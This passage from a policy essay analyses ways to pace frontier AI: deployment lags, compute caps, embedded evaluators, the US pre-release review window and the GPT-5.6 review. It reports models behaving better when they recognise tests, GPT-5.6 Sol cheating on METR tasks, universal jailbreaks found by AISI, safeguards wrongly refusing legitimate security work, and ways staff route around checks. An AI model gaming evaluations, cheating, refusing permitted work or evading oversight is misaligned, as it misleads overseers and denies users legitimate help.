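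The waiting period then begins. The legislature or a standards body sets its length, which starts at 10 days and may later rise to 90. Until it ends, the company may keep training that checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. Wang expects the period to lengthen because more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that arise when many agents work together or when one agent works for a long time and remembers what it did.

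Wang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint but decided against it because companies would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep discovering better methods during the pause and then apply them all at once, much as software changes held back during a freeze are released together afterward.

The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. A company that wrongly claims its model falls outside the rule would face a penalty. Models below a set level of capability are exempt, so a company would not need an auditor for a small spelling corrector.

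The auditor may also release a single checkpoint early in an emergency, if a harmful model is already causing damage and the company has just trained one that could counter it. The release applies only to that incident, and the standards body must confirm or revoke it within a set time. Package cooldowns have a looser exemption for security updates, and an attacker could trigger it by reporting a flaw.

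A company that files a checkpoint every day under a ten-day rule has nothing new to use for the first ten days. After that, one checkpoint clears each day, so the engineers work without interruption, always using a model that is ten days old.

### How much a lag slows the loop

The same is true of longer waits. Researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its waiting period, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one.

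Suppose, as a simplification, that newer models double a company's research speed every six months. Engineers using a model *L* days behind the newest would then work at 2<sup>−*L*/183</sup> of the speed possible with the newest one. A 60-day lag would cut their speed by about 20 per cent, and a 14-day lag by about 5 per cent.

These percentages slightly overstate the loss. Slower research also means that the newest model improves more slowly, so a 60-day-old model is not quite so far behind it. To allow for this, let *v*(*t*) be research speed on day *t*, and suppose that the speed rises in proportion to the research already built into the model in use. Without a lag, it grows at a rate *g* per day. With a lag, today's gain comes from research done *L* days ago:

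*v*′(*t*) = *g* *v*(*t* − *L*)

Steady growth at a rate *r* satisfies this equation if *r* = *g*e<sup>−*rL*</sup>. Solving for *r* gives the new doubling time.

| Waiting period | Time for research speed to double | Delay after three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 days | none |
| 14 days | 192 days | about 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 220 days | almost 4 months |
| 90 days | 237 days | about 5½ months |
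| Nine months | 327 days | about 14 months |

Each doubling takes longer by roughly half to two-thirds of the waiting period. This pattern is useful even though the choice of three doublings is arbitrary and real companies improve their models in jumps and run short of chips.

A lag has a much larger proportional effect when the loop is fast. If newer models doubled research speed every five days, a 60-day lag would stretch each doubling to about 25 days. The 60-day lag would also limit a company to about six generations of models a year, each built with the help of the one before, however quickly the models worked. A 14-day lag would allow 26. This is the best argument for a lag, since it slows research most, proportionally, in the situation that most worries its supporters.

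Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and so limits the chain reaction. The comparison slightly overstates what a waiting period can do. Operators can shut a reactor down by inserting enough rods, but in the equation above *r* stays positive for any finite lag. A lag delays each generation without reducing how much that generation contributes to the next.

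### Forecasts of the delay

Two groups have estimated how much the waiting periods would delay AI progress, using a far more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own results, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the other group's. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

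| Milestone | Source | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated | Lifland | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Nearly all white-collar work automatable | Lifland | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The figures differ mainly because they describe different milestones. The later the milestone, the more generations of models the company has to hold back before reaching it. The two analyses may also have used different settings. The analyses do not confirm each other, because both rely on the same underlying model.

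For his longer estimate, Lifland assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would achieve less, because companies could use the small improvements immediately. The estimates are also medians from wide ranges of outcomes.

*AI Takeoff*, by the forum user ronbodkin (2026), takes a model derived from the project's and varies how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a research result will hold up in real use. In the model, AI can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if that judgement improves as fast as the project assumes, or by February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. The 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

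The size of the delay is probably less uncertain than the date, because the same assumption applies with and without the wait. In the simplified calculation, a 60-day wait adds 38 days to a doubling that would otherwise take six months and 34 days to one that would take two months. The number of doublings left before models become dangerous matters more, but nobody knows it.

Even so, the forecasts fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, as Gould and Bostock object. Their objection is hard to answer with these numbers, since 126 days is about a third of a year. The simplified calculation suggests that a company would need a lag of more than six months to gain a year over three doublings. That lag is closer to the nine months that Lifland and colleagues had proposed.

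Häggström's cruder estimate of the delay from the 14-day wait is less discouraging. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. Progress would not actually stop, so this is a generous upper bound, and he still finds it absurdly small.

The six-week training delay probably slows progress less than the 14-day wait, even though it is longer. Lifland's median estimate is that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. The delay also happens only once, while the 14-day wait recurs with each new model. But Anthropic postponed the run to get safety work done,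 so it is fairer to judge the delay by whether the model's weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November.

### Limiting the computing power for research

Another way to slow the loop is to limit the chips a company may use to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the rapid final stage of self-improvement by about a year. That is a much larger effect than Gould and Bostock or Lifland expect from a 60-day wait.

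A plausible reason is that an older model can replace a newer one more easily than a better model can make up for a shortage of chips. An agent may propose a thousand promising experiments overnight, but the company can run only as many as it has hardware for.

Under the cap, a company can move its chips to other work. In one of their illustrations, a company cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. The share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and safety research and the filters that catch misuse also get more. This should soften the loss to investors, provided customers want that much more AI.

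Enforcing the cap requires knowing what every chip is used for. In the fuller version of the proposal by Dean and Larsen, a company logs each job with its owner, the hardware, the hours and, where relevant, the model. It sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, and might publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor checks them. The company also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it has classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders can check the classification.

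Sorting jobs is the weak point, because much research makes a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, and admit that many cases will be borderline. They think their basic auditing method is too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

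A deployment lag requires some of the same sorting, because an auditor must tell whether an engineer used the new model for capability research or for something else. Lifland and colleagues advised governments to choose either a lag or minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety work. But a cap and a lag guard against partly different dangers. Under a cap alone, engineers could let an untested model rewrite its successor's training code on the day the model was finished. A lag prevents this until the waiting period ends.

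### What testers can find in 14 days

The forecasts measure only how much a waiting period delays the next models. A waiting period could also lower risk by giving testers time to find faults in the current model. As with software packages, the value of that time depends on how quickly testers find them.

Testers can look for common failures quickly because they can run many copies of a model at once. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 short test runs without a serious failure would put the true rate below three in 10,000. That may not be low enough, because a rate of three in 10,000 would mean 300 serious failures if engineers gave the model a million tasks.

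Problems that develop slowly are harder to catch during a waiting period. If an agent gradually drifts from its instructions over a month-long project, a 14-day wait ends before the first test of that length has finished, and running more copies does not make the test shorter. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real work, in which case more days of the same tests add very little.

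Some failures happen before the wait begins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's 14-day wait starts only when training ends. Wang's rule would improve on this by giving testers earlier checkpoints, but it would also let the company keep training a checkpoint during the wait. Agents can do damage during training if they can reach the outside world.

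Apollo Research, which tests AI models for companies, also points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Two weeks may be enough to examine those procedures. Testers could check that the company's monitoring covers every place where engineers will run the model, and that someone can shut it down at any hour. These checks have a definite end, so a team could complete them before engineers start using the model.

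Anthropic has not tied the end of its wait to any such result. A company could hold the model back on day 15 unless the testers have finished an agreed list of tests and an independent person has signed it.

It would also help to have more people test a model first. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Customers and outside researchers would then try a model before it helped to build the next one. Brinton calculates that between February and September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees scored on average about five points higher than the public ones on a capability index.

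Brinton's rule is simple to check, but it could give a company in a hurry a new reason to release models early. Anthropic, for example, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Under the rule, that pause would also keep its own engineers from using the models. Yet a model that is unsafe for the public because it would help a criminal can still be reasonably safe for supervised staff to use.

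### Who checks a voluntary wait

An outsider cannot see whether an Anthropic engineer used a new model during a waiting period. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In September he called them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has since begun working with METR in this way.

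An evaluator would need to know when training ended and when someone first used the model for capability research. The end of training can be hard to date because companies keep adjusting a model after the main training run, but a hash filed with an auditor fixes a date for one exact version. The date of first use could come from logs like those Dean and Larsen describe, which record who ran which model and what research jobs it launched.

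Other companies are less open. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. If a law imposed a 60-day wait on every company, an evaluator with partial access might be able to confirm only that a company's records were consistent.

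Evaluators who can detect a secret breach still cannot stop a company from openly changing its rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Criticism of that decision was part of what led to a public statement in November that called the company unsafe, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The 14-day wait is also a unilateral commitment, so Anthropic could end it by announcing the change in a blog post. Amodei has described the wait as an experiment from the start.

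That history is a reason to doubt that the wait would last if it became a heavy burden. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will never slow down unless forced, because the company voluntarily postponed a major training run nine months after dropping the commitments. Outsiders disagree about whether the company is sincere. When Anthropic called in June for a global mechanism to slow AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

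Dean and Larsen suggest publishing disclosures where false statements carry penalties, such as in a company's financial reports. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November, so it could state in those reports whether it had kept to the 14 days. This would make lying riskier, but it would not stop the company from announcing that the experiment was over. Only an outside rule could prevent that. A law of the kind Amodei proposes would also let an agency, rather than the company, set the length of the wait.

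### The cost of waiting alone

Competition explains much of the gap between the 14-day and 60-day periods. The threat of losing customers to a rival does not fade during a wait, as a gun buyer's anger does. The Straits Times describes the shorter period as a sign of pressure on AI companies, whose investors want new models quickly.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". On the simplified calculation, a company that waited 60 days for each model while its rivals did not would lose almost four months over three doublings, which could be its whole lead. A 14-day wait would set it back about four weeks. If every company waited 60 days, they would all slow down but stay in much the same order.

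Anthropic's rule may contain a partial exemption, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. If that means the frontier of the whole industry, Anthropic could stop waiting once a rival had pulled clearly ahead. This would limit how much Anthropic lost by waiting alone, but it would also remove the waiting requirement just as the race became close.

Another reason Amodei doesn't want Anthropic to fall behind is that he believes careful companies lead others to adopt better practices, and that the company in front has the most influence. He attributes this influence partly to job candidates, who tell the firms they turn down why they preferred Anthropic. He concedes that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points to Amodei's related concession that a company can still set an example from second place.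 Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think getting other companies to compete on them justifies a race towards superintelligence.

Häggström rejects the whole calculation, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its advantage is that a company can act without anyone else's agreement. Its effect is hard to predict, because the remaining companies might slow down in alarm or might hire the staff and serve the customers that Anthropic gave up.

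The AI Futures Project takes a position between these views. Lifland calls a 60- to 90-day wait a good first step and sees even the 14-day version as useful practice. But he doubts that one or two extra years would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

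Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks companies can build it safely, and he expects it to help cure major diseases, so delay would also harm people. Anthropic's earlier position had a slightly different emphasis. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

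### Would a lag let China catch up?

The worry about China assumes that America's lead is short and that a delay would use it up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the research lead is only a few months, but that the lead in chips matters more. According to Parrack, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about three and a half times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models.

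A 60-day lag that cut this speed by 20 per cent would leave the American company about one and a half times as fast. But Parrack's figure is a rough estimate, and China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips, or by buying more if American export controls failed.

Slowing American AI companies may also slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies train on American models' answers and could steal the models or the methods behind them. If American models were less advanced, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Parrack adds that time spent on security protects a lead that a single theft could otherwise erase. Parrack's point supports Anthropic's training delay more directly than its 14-day wait, since the company postponed the training run partly to make its weights harder to steal.

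The research organisation IFP is more cautious about slowing AI progress. It finds good evidence that AI research is moving towards full automation, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It supports some preparation now, but warns that slowing progress is not a decision to take lightly. A short lag fits that advice better than a pause, because a government could lengthen it later if AI systems turned out to speed up their own development as much as Amodei fears. Officials would need to have learned how to detect violations by then.

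## Government review windows before a model is released

Officials can observe a public release much more easily than an engineer's use of a new model inside a company. In 2026 the US government began examining some frontier models before their release, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Such orders direct federal agencies but cannot by themselves create new legal duties for companies. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos whose hacking abilities alarmed officials.

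### What the order covers

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies only to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified, so developers may have to ask the government whether their model is covered, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon falls outside the definition unless it also has advanced cyber capabilities.

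Under Trump's AI executive order, developers of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the window as access before public release, which leaves out this gap.

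The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company does not have to wait for the government's review. If it does wait and officials are still testing after 30 days, it may go ahead. A gun sale may similarly proceed when a background check takes more than three business days, but the dealer is required to wait until then.

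### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days for review and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. Industry pressure is therefore the likely reason for the shorter window, though Trump's remark about "certain aspects" did not mention its length.

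The effect of the cut depends on how quickly testers find faults. The table uses the same assumption as the package cooldown calculation, that testers find half of the remaining faults in each fixed period.

| Time in which testers find half of the faults | Found in 14 days | Found in 30 days | Found in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 days | 62% | 88% | over 99% |
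| 60 days | 15% | 29% | 65% |

For faults that testers find within days, a 30-day window is nearly as good as a 90-day one. For faults that they find slowly, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 more than halves the share they find. The company also needs time for repairs. If each repair takes ten days and the release date is fixed, only faults found at least ten days before release get repaired in time. In the middle row, that share is 75 per cent for a 30-day window and 24 per cent for the 14-day window that industry preferred.

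### Thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6

The government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before officials had settled the rules. They had until 1 August to define a covered model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to release the model only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

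Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies received access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. It used milder language in public, where its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

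The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, then ran more tests. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model became publicly available on 9 July.

Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch on 26 June, so the limited release delayed public access by 13 days. The month of government previews before the limited release probably added much less delay, because OpenAI and its outside testers were still working on the model's safeguards. The delay customers noticed therefore came after the kind of review the order describes, at a stage for which the order sets no time limit.

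### What testers found

Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), so it is unclear whether CAISI's tests prompted any of them. Test results do not have to be kept secret. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, including the finding that the model's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks.

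Much more is known about the other tests of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, ways around a model's safeguards that work for many forbidden requests. Four private teams began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI reports that before the public launch it dealt with everything they found. If the model had launched on 26 June, the teams would have had 23 days to test beforehand instead of 36, though they could have continued afterwards.

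Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI had inside information that a real attacker would lack, including live feedback from the safeguards, so its speed somewhat exaggerates the danger. But its repeated successes suggest that the number of remaining jailbreaks was a bigger problem than the time testers needed to find one. A longer window would have allowed more repairs, but it would not have shown that no jailbreaks remained.

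METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the result robust. More time would not have solved this problem either.

### Has a voluntary scheme become licensing?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, according to Tom's Hardware. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not enforce this restriction among its users, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls in late June, after weeks of talks during which Anthropic added safeguards.

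Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so no company could treat a request from officials as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Its author had predicted that the order would create a preapproval system in practice when Trump signed it.

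A White House official rejected this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its case as voluntary. Their account is supported by Just Security's argument that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it from trying.

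The legal argument is probably right about a formal permit system, but it gives companies little practical protection. The government already has the power to impose export controls, and a company whose model is off the market loses customers every day it spends in court. In June, the default had in effect changed for OpenAI, whose model stayed restricted until officials were satisfied. The clearest test would be whether a company could release a model over an official objection without being penalized.

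A formal licence would protect companies better in some ways, because it would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not use it to challenge a prolonged review. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Such a law would also make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one, which is hard in Anthropic's case because the company and the administration were already in court over a defence dispute.

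### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had still not published the document on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, so the two articles are not independent criticisms.

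The question about foreign governments matters for safety as well as diplomacy. Tests by AISI, which is part of the British government, produced the most informative public findings about GPT-5.6's safeguards. If the framework kept such testers out until release, an American review could leave a model less thoroughly tested than before.

Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when officials previewed the framework, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants it published. Large physical therapy providers had a similar advantage under Medicare's spending limit because they learned sooner which documents officials wanted.

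Altman predicted in July that OpenAI's next model would have a "much smoother" review. A quicker review could mean that the company was better prepared, or that officials looked less closely. Outsiders cannot tell which without the rules and at least a summary of the results, so later releases are even harder to judge than GPT-5.6.

### Several models in two months

A 30-day window suits a company that releases one major model a year better than one that releases four in eight weeks. But the faster company need not slow down, because its review windows can overlap, as package cooldowns can, without changing the time between releases. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the window in their release schedules.

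The government's testers face more of the strain. The average number of models under review is the number released per day multiplied by the length of the window in days:

(4 / 56) × 30 ≈ 2.1

Five companies releasing at that pace would have ten or eleven models under review at any time. If CAISI had the staff to test only three at once, each model would get the equivalent of about eight days of full attention during its 30-day window. A longer window would not help, because the number of models under review would grow in proportion.

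Officials could review related models together, since companies often release them in families, such as the three sizes of GPT-5.6. Officials could also skip minor updates, but then someone must decide what counts as minor, and several small improvements can add up to a large one. OpenAI continues to modify its models after launch, so the version in use in September may differ from the one testers examined in June.

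### Filing documents without waiting

California and the European Union require companies to disclose information about frontier models but do not make them wait for a government response before release. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a general plan for managing such risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

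Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, a threshold of computing power used in training. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later require the company to restrict or withdraw the model, but the company does not need approval before release.

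| System | What the company must do before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nothing, but it may offer up to 30 days' access | It may release the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report by release day | It may release the model |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce risks | It may release the model |
| US drug approval | Prove that the drug is safe and effective | It may not sell the drug |

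Filing requirements delay users less than a review window does, and they leave a record that outsiders can check. A company that has published a promise to run certain tests risks a penalty if it quietly skips them. But when a report appears on release day, nobody outside the company has time to object before the release, and a false or careless assessment may be discovered only after harm has occurred. Under the federal scheme, officials see the model early, but the public learns almost nothing about what they found.

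The two could work together if a company filed its assessment 30 days before release. Testers could then spend the window trying to disprove specific claims instead of working out where to start.

### Drug reviewers who work to a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers much better evidence of how deadlines affect reviewers than any AI release does. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff. In return, the FDA committed to deciding most applications within set periods, eventually ten months for ordinary drugs and six for urgent ones. Over the following decade, approval times fell by roughly half.

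Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

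FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the result. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but stood by the conclusion. Hard cases also take longer to review, so the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier from the start, in which case the deadline would not have caused their problems.

Two later studies make rushing a more plausible explanation. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and evidence that deadlines cut short the final discussions. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays,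 and that the drugs approved then have more serious side effects. Risky drugs have no obvious reason to reach the end of their review just before Christmas, so it seems more likely that officials were hurrying to finish their work.

Deadlines may save lives even if they cause some mistakes. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The fee system paid for extra reviewers as well as setting deadlines, so a deadline alone might not have the same benefit.

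Congress kept the deadlines, but in 2007 it gave the FDA more power to require safety studies and new warnings after approval. Since 2012 the review clock for most novel drugs has started 60 days after submission, which effectively gives reviewers two more months. The stated aim was to settle more applications in the first round of review.

An FDA reviewer who still has doubts on the last day can refuse the application or ask for more evidence, and the drug stays off the market. Under the executive order, a CAISI tester in the same position can only warn the company, unless another part of government threatens to use export controls. The pressure to finish is similar, but running out of time has worse consequences in CAISI's case. Its testers therefore need to test first for the faults that would do the most damage, even if easier tests would fill a report faster.

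A review window that ends in release by default can still be useful when the company wants to fix what testers find, as OpenAI did with the reported jailbreaks. It is weakest when the company disputes the finding or would lose its lead over a rival by making the repair. One remedy would be to pause the review period when testers document a specific, serious fault, and resume it once the company has repaired the fault. In other cases, companies would still have a fixed date. Congress would have to act to make the pause binding, because the order rules out mandatory clearance.

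### What users and defenders lose by waiting

OpenAI objected that limited access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, holding the model back from everyone would hurt defenders more than attackers.

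A staggered release can instead give defenders a head start. Suppose a software company with access to the model would fix half of the flaws it can find in its products within 30 days. A 13-day head start would let the company fix about 26 per cent of them before attackers could use the same model. A hospital outside the group of 20 would gain nothing directly, but it would be safer if the maker of its operating system were in the group. The choice of partners may therefore matter more than the number of days. The head start helps less if attackers already have an open model that is nearly as good.

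A 13-day delay is a modest inconvenience for ordinary users. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot platform and had tested the model early, says he "quickly started to go insane without it" after losing access, but most people were still using the previous model. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, warns that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. These effects are more likely if delays become long or unpredictable, because a foreign customer can plan around a known 30-day wait but not around an approval that might never come.

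Safeguards may hinder users more than the 13-day wait did. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier safeguards, and acknowledges that they sometimes interfere with legitimate work. A security engineer whose request is wrongly refused can retry it on a weaker model or apply for trusted access, but may still face wrongful refusals long after the wait is over.

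## How delays are routed around

A common objection to designed friction is that people will always route around it. An engineer tired of waiting for permission may look for a way to get the same result without asking, and companies do the same when a law delays something they want. If this objection were right, a delay would stop nobody, and it could do harm by pushing people onto paths no one watches.

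### Six ways to avoid a delay

Staff and companies can avoid friction in at least six ways, which leave different traces.

| Way of avoiding the delay | What it looks like with AI | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Use an uncovered path | An engineer gives an agent a colleague's password | A comparison of what each login did with what someone approved |
| Split a large step | A team asks for 40 tables in 40 requests, each too small for a full review | The total access each agent has gained over several months |
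| Relabel the step | A company calls a much stronger model a minor update | Test scores and permissions before and after the change |
| Act before the rule starts | A company deploys a model the week before a waiting period becomes law | Launches per week before and after the rule's announcement |
| Claim an emergency | A team uses the emergency procedure whenever a deadline is close | Emergency permissions matched with outage reports, and the date each one ended |
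| Comply in form only | A team copies its safety evidence from an old request | An independent check of a sample of approved requests |

People can avoid a delay by taking a path the rule doesn't cover, such as buying a gun from a neighbour, or using a new model inside a company when the rule only covers its release. Some find such a path without looking for one. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) notes that staff also reach unapproved AI through features embedded in business software they already use. Others comply only in form, by approving an agent's prompts reflexively.

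Most of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. A team that requests access to one database table at a time may be doing so out of caution, and some emergencies are real. An auditor can use the records listed in the table to decide where to look, but they do not prove that anyone meant to avoid a review.

### When small mergers no longer needed a wait

Some of the best evidence on avoidance comes from company mergers. Before 1976, American rivals often merged quietly, hoping that by the time the government noticed, their operations would be too entangled to separate. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act then made firms notify the government of large deals and wait 10 to 30 days before closing them. In 2001 the reporting threshold rose from about $15 million to $50 million, without changing which mergers were legal.

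Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to find out what the notice and the wait had been achieving. He compared newly exempt deals with deals that were still large enough to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors, which the government might try to block, with all other mergers. The estimated effect is

(Δ*C*<sub>exempt</sub> − Δ*O*<sub>exempt</sub>) − (Δ*C*<sub>reported</sub> − Δ*O*<sub>reported</sub>)

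where Δ*C* is the change after 2001 in the number of mergers between competitors and Δ*O* is the change in the number of other mergers. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that made mergers between competitors more common at every size, such as a general trend towards consolidation.

Notifications fell by 70 per cent, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Competitors completed about 324 more mergers a year than they otherwise would have, or about a tenth of all mergers in the sample. In his *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), Wollmann reports that the estimate barely changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

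The increase in mergers after the old rule was relaxed suggests that the rule had been preventing hundreds of mergers a year. If firms had been routing around it, relaxing it would have made little difference. The risk of an investigation probably deterred firms more than the wait did. The exemption spared every small deal the wait and the filing fee, yet almost all the extra mergers were between competitors, who had the most to fear from an investigation. A 30-day wait without any review would probably have deterred far fewer mergers.

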